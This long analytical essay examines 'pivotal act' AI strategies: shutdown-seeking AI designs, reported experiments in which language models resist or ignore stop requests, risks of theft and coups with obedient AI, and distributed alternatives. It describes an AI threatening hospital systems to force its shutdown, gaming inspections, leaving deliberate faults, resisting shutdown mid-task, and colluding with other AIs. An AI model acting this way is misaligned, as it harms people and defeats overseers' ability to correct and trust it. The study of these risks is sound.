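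To get any work from an AI that seeks shutdown, the group must keep it from its off-switch with a barrier that even this AI can't overcome. A long random password might work if several people each held part of it. Intelligence doesn't help much with guessing random digits, but the AI could still try to get the password from those who hold it.

### One act in return for shutdown

Suppose a group tries the design with the GPU plan. The operators order the AI to melt the chips and promise to enter the password when it has finished. The AI designs and releases the nanomachines. The operators inspect data centers and warehouses around the world. If they are satisfied, they switch the AI off.

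The AI doesn't care whether the chips melt, so it will melt them only if that is its best route to being shut down. The best route depends on how much the AI minds waiting. The table compares four routes, using invented figures. In the third column, immediate shutdown is worth 1, and shutdown is worth 5% less for each month of delay. In the last column, delay doesn't change the value.

| Route | Time and chance of shutdown | Value if delay matters | Value if it doesn't |
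|---|---|---|---|
| Careful act | 12 months, 99% | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Hasty act | 1 month, 90% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Threaten the operators | same day, 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prepare for ten years, then act | 120 months, 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 |

An impatient AI rushes the act, while a perfectly patient one spends ten years rearranging the world so that nothing can interfere with its shutdown, an outcome Conitzer also wants to prevent. With these figures, the AI chooses the careful act only if it discounts delay by between 0.01% and 0.8% a month. The range is fairly wide, but the designers would have to estimate these times and probabilities for a plan that the AI hasn't yet invented.

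The inspection gives the AI a reason to satisfy the inspectors, which it could do without honestly completing the task. It could build machines that destroy only the chips people are likely to check, or persuade the operators that a quick inspection is enough. A longer inspection would catch more faults, but it would also keep a dangerous AI running and give it more reason to look for another way out.

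Threats are the most worrying of these routes. An AI that can reach every GPU can presumably reach hospital computers too, and it could damage a few and offer to stop if somebody switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson consider the objection that their AI might scare or annoy people into ending its run. They reply that people can let it shut down, learn from the failure and redesign its surroundings so that misbehavior brings no benefit. To make threats less attractive than work, they suggest a *slow shutdown*, in which the operators first reduce the AI's computing power to a level at which it is still on but can no longer do anything to hasten its shutdown.

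This is a reasonable answer for their example of an AI that produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, because the failure does little harm and people can try again. It is weaker when the threat comes from an AI in the middle of a pivotal act, because the first attempt may already have hurt a great many people. For a slow shutdown, the operators must also be able to cut the AI's computing power against its wishes. Still, the AI has no use for the world once it is off, so giving in to it would usually end the danger, unlike giving in to an AI that wanted to maximize paperclips.

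The bargain also depends on whether the AI believes the operators' promise. After it had melted every GPU, they would probably want it to do other things for them. Conitzer worries that people would keep making shutdown harder to get more work out of the AI, even after it had become uncomfortably capable. If the AI in the table thought the operators had only a 50% chance of keeping their promise, the value of the hasty act would fall from 0.86 to 0.43, and threatening them would become its best option.

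A promise of suspension is harder to make attractive to an AI than a promise of permanent shutdown. If the AI wants never to run again, it has a reason to destroy the stored copy that its operators want to keep. If it wants only a temporary shutdown, Goldstein and Robinson warn that it might set up defenses before it stops, so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. They also mention that training could accidentally produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible. That AI would benefit from leaving faults in its work, because each one would give people a reason to wake it and then switch it off again.

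### Indifference to what comes after

A shutdown-seeking AI doesn't care what happens after it is off. In one way this suits a pivotal act very well, because the AI comes closer than most designs to doing the task and nothing else. Once it has earned its shutdown password, it has no reason to stay on and guard the result, whereas an AI whose goal is to have no working GPUs would have a reason to stop people from rebuilding them.

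The same indifference makes the AI careless about side effects. Suppose nanomachines that dissolve after a month take a week longer to design than ones that spread forever. The AI will choose the ones that spread forever if the inspectors won't notice before they enter the password. It does this without ill will, because the extra week would delay its shutdown and the harm would come too late to affect it.

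Goldstein and Robinson expect an AI that seeks shutdown to build safe subagents, because a badly designed one might pursue its task in a way the AI doesn't want. Their argument seems right for faults that could interfere with the AI's shutdown, but it gives the AI no reason to worry about a subagent that goes wrong a year after the shutdown.

The operators could include self-dissolving machines in the order and withhold the password until the machines were gone. They could do the same for any other harm they thought of and could check in time. But the AI would give no weight to a harm that nobody thought to include, whereas an AI that shared human values might avoid it without being told. This strengthens the foresight argument, because the operators must foresee every shortcut that would get the AI its password sooner, as well as the honest mistakes.

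An impact penalty would help, and Conitzer recommends combining the two methods. But the penalty would have to cover the period after the shutdown, so the AI would again have a goal about the future of the world, and that goal would lack some of the simplicity that made shutdown attractive.

The design is even less suitable for an AI that stays on to guard the result. If that AI were the only thing keeping rival projects from rebuilding their chips, its sudden shutdown could be a disaster. Conitzer describes a similar case, in which the world has come to depend on a very capable AI that finally works out how to switch itself off. He suggests locks that the AI can open either immediately or never, so that it doesn't succeed after ten years of trying.

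### What current models do when told to stop

Nobody has built an AI with shutdown as its only goal and the power to perform a pivotal act. Researchers have tested whether language models, which have no such goal, stop when told to. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered any further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

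Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction, which said that shutdown took priority over the current task, reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else in the prompt.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions also explained how to shut down. The models also complied when the prompt said that developers would erase them and replace them with a more capable system. If they had been trying to preserve themselves, this prompt should have made them resist more. Thorstad adds that the original experiment used a single task in which nobody would be harmed, and that most of the persistent resistance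 came from one model.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of work. It took recordings of AI agents fixing software bugs, carrying out tasks on a computer's command line, and working with real developers. It cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their real operator. Seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions made 63,000 tests. The table gives the share of tests in which each model failed to comply. The last column comes from a smaller set of runs in which the models could not check who had sent the request.

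| Model | Bug fixes | Command line | Developer sessions | Command line, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

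Much of the models' disobedience when there was no signature check may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. That caution is useful when an order is fake. When the team hid a fake request to stop in files that the models read during their work, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok in 15, while Fable stopped once and Qwen never did. An AI that guards the world against rival projects would need to ignore stop orders from those rivals while still obeying its operators.

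However, 61% of the failures to comply in the developer sessions came after the model had received confirmation that the request's signature was genuine.

Both studies interrupted models that had something left to do, so the results may overstate how often an AI would refuse to stop once it had finished. The reasons that Biyani and colleagues recorded support this. In the developer sessions, 26% of the failures came with an explanation that the task came first, and another 8% with a claim that the work was nearly done. The models gave the least trouble, in all three kinds of work, when the request said that the task had been canceled. (A model's stated reason may not be its real one.)

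The evidence from late interruptions is mixed. In the bug-fixing tests, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. In one case, Kimi had confirmed the request and finished the repair, but put off stopping because it hadn't yet submitted the work. In the command-line tests, failures peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. An AI whose task has a clear end might be easy to stop once it had finished. But an AI ordered to keep the number of working GPUs at zero would never finish, so stopping it would always mean interrupting unfinished work, as in these tests.

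Biyani and colleagues point out that the tests would also give a perfect score to an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model with bad goals of its own might resist shutdown more. A test closer to the situation after a pivotal act would let an agent finish its task, leave it running with all its tools, and record what it did before anyone asked it to stop.

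## Who controls an AI that stays available

Suppose a group solves all of these problems. Its AI carries out its operators' orders, reports honestly on what it is doing, and stops when they tell it to. The operators could still order something terrible, and somebody else could take the AI from them.

### Conflict over access

The reader who raised the choice in April 2023 also considered an AI that stays in a sealed computer, ready to destroy GPUs again whenever a particular group of people asks. The reader thought a full-scale military confrontation over access to it would be almost inevitable.

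Other governments would have reason to be alarmed. They would have just watched the AI destroy hardware inside their borders, and they would have only its operators' word that it wouldn't destroy their air defenses next. An obedient AI is also worth stealing, because it will serve whoever can give it orders, and a stolen password could be enough to do that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that cyber-attacks, unlike other forms of warfare, can give the attacker control of the military power they disable.

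"Almost inevitable" still seems too strong. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own, not by attacking. But a pivotal act is meant to keep rivals from building their own AI, so they could only seize this one, destroy it or live with it. They would probably live with it if it could defeat any attack. War seems likeliest if they think they can reach its operators or its power supply first. (Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that even planning such an act harms the institution that plans it.)

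Suspending the AI doesn't remove this danger. Once somebody restarts a stored copy, it can do everything the AI could do, and until then it can't help defend itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines the systems AI companies use internally, notes that insiders or outsiders could steal one and use it to seize power.

A permanent shutdown removes the danger only if nobody can rebuild the AI. Its makers would still know how they built it, and a government that wanted another could hire or kidnap them. Rebuilding it might first require new chips, if the pivotal act destroyed the old ones. Rival governments would also have to believe that no copy was left, which is very hard to prove.

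### A deadline inside the group

The people in control can also fall out with one another. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Cederborg describes how this could use up the time that the AI was supposed to provide. He deliberately makes very generous assumptions about the AI and then goes through what could still happen:

1. A group of people is working on a method of making its own members smarter. They try each new version on only a quarter of the group, in case it has side effects that they don't notice immediately.
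2. They build a limited AI that uploads them and gives them unlimited time to work, safe from every outside rival. It also keeps them calm and sane, and it ensures that any sovereign they launch will have exactly the goal they choose.
3. The AI lets them launch a sovereign if a majority votes for it. A majority can also take away a member's vote, which is a precaution against side effects.
4. They already have a popular proposal for the sovereign's goal. Nobody has found a serious flaw in it, and they plan to study it for a long time before they decide.
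5. The newest quarter of the group realizes that the method has changed their values. The others could discover this at any moment and take away their votes.
6. The newest quarter campaigns for an immediate launch. They are the most capable people in the group, and probably the most persuasive, so they may well win.

In a group of 100, the newest 25 would need only 26 of the other 75 votes for a majority. They could also argue honestly that the AI that runs their surroundings might be manipulating them, and that the next version of the method might produce a powerful mind that hides its alien values.

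They have a reason to gamble because the others would settle many details of the sovereign without them, such as how it should resolve disagreements between people and who could veto its plans. Suppose an immediate launch is worth 100 to them if the goal is sound, and waiting is worth 60. If a flawed goal is worth 0, they gain by launching if they think the chance of a flaw is below 40%. If a flawed goal could be worth −1,000, the limit falls to about 3.6%. So the story is most convincing if the flaw is terrible but they consider it very unlikely. Cederborg agrees that they might also confess and hope for an acceptable outcome.

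Such a flaw has a precedent in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a sovereign should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. According to Cederborg, one version of it, which appeared on Arbital, would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the most to those who want to do the most harm. He considers the likely result far worse than extinction, and nobody noticed the problem for many years. The smarter people in his story might not notice such a problem either, since building an AI that pursues a chosen goal takes different skills from judging whether the goal is good. He compares this to the difference between putting a man on the Moon and predicting how the project will affect society.

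The AI's help makes the early launch more tempting. If the AI had shut down after uploading everyone, the newest quarter would have had to build a sovereign without it, and the risk of accidentally giving the sovereign the wrong goal would have been a good reason to wait.

In his second version, ordinary people control the limited AI and need a two-thirds majority in a referendum to launch a sovereign. One side has enough votes now, but its opponents gain support every year. If that side has 72% and loses one percentage point a year, it can win a vote for only five more years, even if the AI could protect everybody for longer. This gives that side a reason to launch its favorite design before anyone has studied the design properly.

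Commenters disputed whether an AI like this would have performed a pivotal act at all. One said that an act isn't pivotal if it doesn't provide ample time. Another pointed to the brain-scanning example in the definition, where the researchers may still fail, and the first commenter accepted this point. Cederborg removed the words "Pivotal Act AI" from his title because they implied that launching the AI was good. Launching it would protect people from rival projects but might also lead to an outcome worse than extinction.

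He then described a clearer case, in which an AI saves nearly everyone from almost certain death by shutting down all its rivals, and people have to choose a sovereign's goal in a hurry. Only one of the candidate goals is flawed. A sovereign pursuing it would reduce both suffering and the population, so gently that humanity would die out within a few dozen generations without anybody minding. The plan includes a simulated judge who can veto the outcome, but the judge is too anxious to object. One reader concluded that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

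Cederborg concedes that every detail makes his scenario less likely. If each of the six steps had a 70% chance, the whole scenario would have a 12% chance. He answers that one plausible scenario is enough to refute anyone who says it's safe to leave the study of sovereigns' goals where it is now, because they have to rule out every such scenario. This refutes someone who sees no danger, but not someone who thinks the danger is small. If there were ten independent scenarios with a 12% chance each, there would be a 72% chance that at least one came true, but nobody knows how many there are. The referendum is better evidence for his general point because, once the limited AI exists, it requires only a voting rule and ordinary politics.

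In *Corrigibility could make things worse*, Cederborg adds that an AI can be fully corrigible in one context and not at all in another. It might accept every correction while it blocks rival projects, but none when its operators discuss their next AI's goal. Years of good behavior while blocking projects could lead the operators to trust it in those discussions too.

### How far the outcome depends on the operators

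One online comparison of five ways AI might turn out well includes estimates of how much each relies on "human safety", roughly whether the people in control have good judgement and good intentions. A "pivotal tool" in this comparison is an AI that performs a pivotal act and then waits for instructions. The table gives some of the estimates, which its author calls subjective.

| How things turn out well | Difficulty of making the AI safe | Reliance on human safety | Lead needed over rivals |
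|---|---|---|---|
| A sovereign takes over and pursues human values | Very high | Low | High |
| A pivotal tool performs a limited act | Medium | High | High |
| Corrigible AIs compete successfully with other AIs | High | High | None |
| Countries agree to limit AI and use safe systems to improve life | Low | Medium | None |
| AI assistants help with research | Low | Medium | Low |

A pivotal tool is easier to make safe than a sovereign, but it relies much more on the people who use it. One commenter thought this reliance should be low, and imagined competent, careful operators who would order something like "Give me the ability to shut-down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future", with as little disruption as possible, and so prevent later trouble.

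Someone replied that this made bad judgement less likely to cause trouble but left the outcome just as dependent on judgement. This seems right, since a passenger relies on an excellent pilot as much as on a poor one. The sample order also asks for a lasting power, so the operators would have to decide for years which projects were unsafe. Arbital had already warned that a task AI is a constant temptation to its users, and the comparison's author thinks that even well-meaning users could go wrong. They might gain power faster than their moral development could keep up, or ask the AI for moral advice and get an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

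Another commenter argued that preventing all hostile superintelligences would at least make the world much safer while people worked on alignment. A reader agreed that it would be safer but wasn't sure about "much", because many governments would want the AI, and its makers would have destabilized international politics by acting unilaterally. Another reader suggested "medium" instead of "high" for the corrigible AIs if they acted on what their users would want after reflection. This resembles Christiano's variant of a task AI, which predicts its operators' orders. Such an AI relies less on its operators' present judgement, but they have less control over it.

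The hopeful scenario in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* depends on the first people to control an obedient superhuman AI. They would see how dangerous the situation was, ban further AGI projects, share the benefits widely, and use the AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Then they would use it to help build a sovereign AI with good values "before some sociopath(s) gets ahold of the reins of power".

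In a related discussion, someone with a similar hope guessed that only about 1% of people are too cruel to share nearly unlimited wealth. If 20 people controlled the AI in turn, each with a 1% chance of being that cruel, the chance that at least one was would be 18%. The same person admitted that people who want power tend to get it, so 1% may be too low for those who end up in charge. At 10% each, the chance would be 88%. The risk from operators therefore grows as the AI stays in service and more people control it, even if the AI never changes.

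### Seizing power with an obedient AI

A traditional coup needs many conspirators, and any of them can refuse to take part or reveal the plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a small group with highly advanced AI systems could stage a coup without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects such attempts to come from a country's enemies, from people at the companies that build its military systems, or from those already in office. Any of these groups might be able to gain control of an AI that had performed a pivotal act. A foreign intelligence service could steal it, its makers could use it against their own government, or that government could take it over and use it to stay in power.

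Power can change hands without anyone planning a coup. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, governments could come to depend on a very advanced AI for critical operations. If one company's AI were the only thing enforcing a worldwide ban on AGI, governments would find it hard to refuse the company anything.

A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* observed, with some irony, that if AIs took over a country on somebody's orders and handed the power to that person, alignment would seem to be working. But the commenter also thought that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to keep the power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily have other people watch it while it did so, which would give an AI that only appeared obedient a very good chance to betray them.

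*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why people can't correct it, including when the AI does what its operators intend. This is hard to show for most AI companies, because courts, police and competitors can still act against them.

If a pivotal AI can overpower every rival project, it can probably overpower a court's officers too, so its operators could defy the court. It's harder to show that the operators would do harm, but they needn't be sociopaths to do it. If they were afraid of extinction, it might seem reasonable to them to ban GPUs, then ordinary computers when developers switched to those, and then the encrypted messages that people used to organize secret projects.

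### Safeguards and what they cost

The operators could require several people to approve each order. Suppose five people each hold a key, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt. Each also has a 10% chance of being dead, missing or unwilling to help when something needs repair. If all these chances are independent, the number of keys that an order requires makes a large difference:

| Keys required | Chance that corrupt keyholders can misuse the AI | Chance that too few people approve a repair |
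|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Three keys are a weaker compromise than they appear, because the keyholders' chances of being corrupted won't be independent. A government could threaten five employees of the same company at once, and the newest quarter in Cederborg's story all changed their values together. Keyholders from rival countries would be harder to corrupt as a group, and their governments would have less reason to attack if they could also block a second act. But repairs to failing hospitals might have to wait while one of those governments bargained over its key.

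The operators could also let any one keyholder stop the AI but require three to give it a new order. This would protect people from most misuse, but a rival who bribed a single keyholder could switch off an AI that was guarding the world.

A waiting period would help with Cederborg's shrinking majority. If people had to approve a sovereign in two referendums thirty years apart, a side that expected to fall below two-thirds in five years would gain nothing by rushing the first. But it would have thirty years to stop its opponents from gaining votes. The rules would also have to exempt urgent repairs, because delaying them would be disastrous. People who wanted to avoid the wait would then present other changes as repairs.

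An expiry date would limit how long anyone could misuse the AI, but a perfectly obedient AI would ignore the date if its operators told it to. To prevent this, its designers would have to either make it refuse that order, which would make it less corrigible, or give outsiders a way to switch it off. After the date, the AI could no longer repair its pivotal act. The date would also create a deadline like the one in Cederborg's story, because anyone who wanted to use the AI for something else would have to do so before it expired.

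A group that suspends its AI could instead erase the stored copy after a fixed period. How long it should wait depends on how quickly the chance of finding a new fault falls. Suppose this chance is 2% in the first year and halves every five years. Suppose also, as in the worked comparison, that a suspended AI could repair an extra 40% of the damage and that a theft would do ten times as much harm as the fault. Storing the copy for another year is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a fault that year is more than 25 times the chance of theft. If the risk of theft is 0.02% a year, the group should erase the copy after ten years. At 0.04% it should do so after five, and at 0.08% it shouldn't store the AI at all. Erasing the copy after ten years leaves a chance of just under 4% that a fault appears later, when only people can repair the damage.

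*We should think about the pivotal act again* goes further and proposes a "gentle foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid growth in power. The AI would show what it could do without hurting anyone, then switch itself off and leave humanity to choose its own rules. If nobody kept a copy, nobody could steal or misuse the AI, and there would be much less to repair because it wouldn't have destroyed anything. But the demonstration would also show every government that such an AI was possible, and the plan works only if they all respond with restraint.

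Any plan to erase the AI also has to deal with existing copies. The group could encrypt the AI before storing it and split the key among five people, so that any three could open the file. If three of them later destroyed their shares, nobody could open any copy, even a stolen one, unless one of the three had secretly kept a duplicate.

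## Replacing the single act with many bounded steps

A group needs split keys and expiry dates only because it has put so much power into one AI. Some researchers think the group's mistake came earlier, when it decided to make the whole change through one act. If many institutions made the change in pieces, each using AI for limited jobs, people could correct or switch off one system without having foreseen everything and without losing all their protection.

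### What planning an act does to a lab

Critch argued for this in two posts in 2022. In the first, he considered a lab that intends to use its AGI to shut down all other labs by force, whether by hacking them, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware or threatening them. He expects the intention alone to do harm years before the lab has an AGI. The lab has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Those people will find it hard to work with outsiders and, as the staff grows, to trust one another. Some will leave and talk about the plan. Rival labs will then fear for their property, and for their own safety if an attack goes wrong, so they will take more risks to get an AGI first.

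The second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, considers this from a chief executive's point of view. An employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also walk out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against their employer.

These are predictions, and Critch doesn't cite a lab that went through any of this. They also won't persuade someone who thinks everyone will die unless a lab acts, since that person would accept a miserable workplace in exchange for survival. The predicted racing is harder to dismiss, because it would make other labs more likely to build AGI carelessly, which the plan was meant to prevent.

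Critch also thinks the first lab has an alternative to stopping the careless projects itself, though he accepts that one of them will probably cause extinction if the world lets them continue. The lab will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has an AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted that they were possible. The outsiders can then help to regulate AI. Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaks onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI labs to plan to build them.

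### The AI immune system

Critch calls the result a *pivotal outcome*, and he calls it a *pivotal process* when many institutions work together to bring that outcome about. In his example, the whole internet becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this "AI immune system" on the world, but a process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others installed them in their own territory. He considers the process safer because the world doesn't change all at once, and easier because nobody causes alarm by trying to change it alone. He admits that it would take a lot of coordination and doesn't claim that people will manage it.

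Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who opposed it. He also asked who would control the drones, and whether the world dictatorship running the emitters would stay friendly to its citizens.

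Another reader thought that non-nuclear emitters might still need explosive warheads. A US system that suspected a rogue AI in China would then fire a missile at China. If the network watched 10 billion devices and wrongly flagged one in a billion each day (both figures are invented), it would fire by mistake ten times a day. Someone else argued that software able to recognize a rogue AI would need to be complex and frequently updated, which would probably make it hackable. The AI could then silence the alarm until it had moved out of the emitters' range.

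Critch had asked readers to set aside whether the immune system would work, because he only wanted to show how institutions could share the job. That's reasonable, but Yudkowsky's questions are partly about how they would share it. If countries join voluntarily, no one has to coerce them, but a careless project would have good reason to move to a country that hadn't joined.

Dividing the system makes it easier to correct but also easier to get around. A country whose emitters misfire can switch them off without disarming anybody else. But if 50 countries each had their emitters off 2% of the time, independently, there would be a gap somewhere about 64% of the time.

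### Whether any one step has to be decisive

In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs could greatly reduce the risk without any particular act being pivotal. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy" (roughly, the easy opportunities for growth) that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit.

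The arithmetic is on his side if the measures work independently. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and people take ten measures, each of which removes a fifth of whatever risk remains. The risk falls to

0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 5.4%.

The first measure lowers it by ten percentage points and the last by little more than one, so few people would call the last one pivotal. But the measures may not be independent. One reader liked Christiano's argument but thought it depended on how quickly AI improves. If an AI becomes vastly more capable in a few days, all ten measures might fail together, and people would need a drastic measure that either stopped anyone from deploying such an AI or could withstand it.

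Someone else wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act" because it divides actions into two kinds when their effects vary by degree. This critic said the term also encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which mostly aren't what makes complex systems safe. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defense, so that one failure doesn't spread. A team of heroic firefighters could save the plant on a bad day, but most of its safety comes from those layers.

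A defender of the term answered that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future. The critic found this implausible. As AIs become more powerful, developers may have to align them simply to make them useful, and this pressure could build up without any event that looked important at the time. (The critic didn't claim that the pressure would be enough.)

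I think the critic is right that a series of small changes could in principle be enough, and that the word "pivotal" makes this easy to overlook. But the term also forces people to say how the danger ends. Another participant, who was generally unsure about pivotal acts, pointed out that many vague plans sound helpful but don't end the danger, even when combined.

### Services instead of one agent

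Reducing the risk in steps may still require very capable AI at some of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that this capability can come from many separate systems, each providing a service. For example, a translation program may draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world, but its job ends when it has translated the sentence, and gathering resources or protecting itself would only waste effort. Drexler thinks practically every useful task has limits like these or could easily have them, even if the system doing it is far more intelligent than any person.

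In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) had already contrasted two ways of developing superintelligence. On the dangerous path, a system improves itself without guidance, learns about the whole world, forms long-range goals and carries out global plans. On the safer path, people train specialists on selected knowledge and give each one a problem and a fixed amount of computing resources. The specialist completes its task by delivering an answer. People can start it from the same saved copy each time, so it doesn't carry information from one job to the next.

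Mickey's broomstick had a limited goal, but there was no limit on the effort it could spend on it. A service also has limits that its operators impose from outside. This is an advantage, though it would be lost if the system acquired its own goal beyond producing the answer. Drexler expects developers to select against such goals, because planning for anything except the task makes a system less efficient.

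Under this arrangement, people could correct a mistake by ordering a new design. In Drexler's scheme for engineering projects, one system discusses with the researchers what they want, and another turns their wishes into technical specifications. Other systems generate designs, simulate them, score them and look for flaws, and people compare the designs that remain. Suppose a laboratory then builds a scanner for a thin slice of a mouse's brain, and the scan comes out blurred. The researchers change the specifications and order a new design. The system that produced the first design didn't need to foresee the blur, and the researchers can fix it without that system, which stopped running long ago.

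Some invented numbers show how much inspections can help. Suppose the project has 20 stages, each with a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. If nobody inspects anything, the chance of at least one fault is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

If an inspection after each stage catches nine faults out of ten, the chance that one gets through is

1 − 0.998²⁰ = 4%.

An AI that submits plans for approval has a reason to influence the people who approve them. Drexler suggests judging its advice by how well things would go *if people followed it*. Suppose a plan is worth 80 if people adopt it and nothing otherwise, and a misleading presentation raises the chance of adoption from 50% to 90%. An AI that cares about actual results expects 40 if it is honest and 72 if it misleads people. An AI that cares only about the result if people adopt the plan expects 80 either way, so it gains nothing by misleading them.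 Drexler warns that competition between developers could still favor systems whose advice is appealing but harmful.

### Too slow or too weak

Twenty inspections that take two months each would add more than three years to the project. Yudkowsky thinks the first groups would have between three months and two years before the technology spread.

Drexler says that oversight needn't slow basic AI research much, such as work on algorithms, because people can set its objectives and monitor it from outside without approving every step. But he expects many applications that affect the world directly to need repeated rounds of work with people, and stopping rival projects would be one of those applications.

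He also thinks people can keep making the strategic decisions even if they let AI make the fast tactical ones, such as guiding a missile. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. This works if a conflict with a rival AI lasts months, but people may not have time to choose if it lasts an afternoon.

Drexler's bounded services could be superhuman, and their safety would come from their limited tasks and resources. Yudkowsky's argument that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop every rival therefore doesn't rule them out. People who want to melt the world's GPUs could get plans for the nanomachines from a superhuman design service. The service's limits no longer apply once it has delivered the plans, and whoever receives them decides what to do next. Drexler thinks that organizations using such services would naturally pursue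 resources and power with them.

Somebody could also ignore this approach and build an unrestricted agent. Drexler thinks that a well-prepared world, with superintelligent security services, could withstand one. These defenses would be something like Critch's immune system, and people would have to finish building them before the agent appeared.

### Small steps that nobody reviews together

Drexler warned in 2015 that people could build a risky system out of safe components. The immune system could easily become one. Suppose one ministry approves a register of AI chips, and another approves sensors in data centers. An army installs emitters for emergencies, and a company supplies software that recognizes rogue AIs. Years later, an official lets the software fire the emitters without waiting for a person, because waiting seems too slow. Each step may have passed its own inspection, but together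 they let a program destroy computers across a continent without anyone having decided that it should be able to.

Inspecting the stages separately won't catch faults that appear only when all the parts work together. If the 20-stage project also had a 5% chance of such a fault, the overall chance of a fault would rise from 4% to about 9%. Somebody has to review the combined system regularly, with the authority to refuse the next step or reverse the last one. The parts at least have separate off-switches, which an AI that performed a pivotal act might not have. But if people have come to depend on the combined system, they may be as reluctant to switch it off as operators would be to switch off an indispensable AI.

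The components might also work together against their inspectors. Yudkowsky fears that an AI checking another AI's design would approve it as part of a bargain between them. Drexler answers that collusion is fragile among many systems with different training, information and objectives, because one critic can expose it. If four critics each miss a flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only 0.16% of the time. Copies of one model may all miss the same flaws, so the figure could be close to 20%. Developers would therefore have to make the critics truly different, which would be hard if only a few companies could train models that were good enough.

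### A ban can be a pivotal act

Bounded steps take time, which people might get by banning the most dangerous projects. When somebody in an online exchange contrasted unilateral pivotal acts with government efforts to slow AI down, another participant replied that a pivotal act doesn't have to be done by one group alone, and that a conventional moratorium that really helped would count as one. This fits the original definition, which depends on how much an action changes the distant future, not on who carries it out. A five-year ban that changed nothing else wouldn't qualify, but one that lasted until people knew how to build a superintelligence safely probably would.

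The same participant doubted that a ban could last long enough with current enforcement methods. Limited task AIs might extend it by improving computer security and chip tracking. The ban could also do less harm if people could still use these AIs for medical research. Later, the AIs might help researchers develop better alignment methods. Each step would make the next one safer, so this version combines a pivotal act with the gradual approach.

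The first person answered that tools powerful enough to enforce such a ban would still make it unilateral in practice. The ban would surprise nearly everyone who now has influence over the world, and the resulting distrust and conflict might raise the risk of extinction even if the ban delayed AGI.

A moratorium also has some of the problems of an AI that keeps running after a pivotal act. Its inspectors must stay in place for years, somebody must be able to correct them, and their work should eventually end. But people have long experience of amending treaties and replacing officials, and no experience of controlling a superintelligence.

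### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group, works out one such agreement in detail. In its proposal, "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Companies have to make all their AI research public, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The plan is meant to avoid both extinction and a period of several months in which a tiny group controls the only superintelligences and could use them to take over the world.

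National governments enforce the plan. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by someone who helped write the scenario, calls joint regulation with China the plan's linchpin. Published research and monitored data centers let each country see what the others are doing. If the deal breaks down, the United States and China can destroy each other's AI hardware, which the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Plan A therefore keeps the idea of destroying chips, but as a mutual threat between two governments rather than a surprise attack by one lab.

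The plan also leaves room to change course. AI abilities increase gradually, which gives safety researchers time to study each level. Around 2035, when AIs match top human experts at almost every task, governments nearly stop further increases. If researchers find a problem, governments can extend the delay. No AI has to predict in 2029 what people will need in 2035, but the governments have to keep agreeing with each other.

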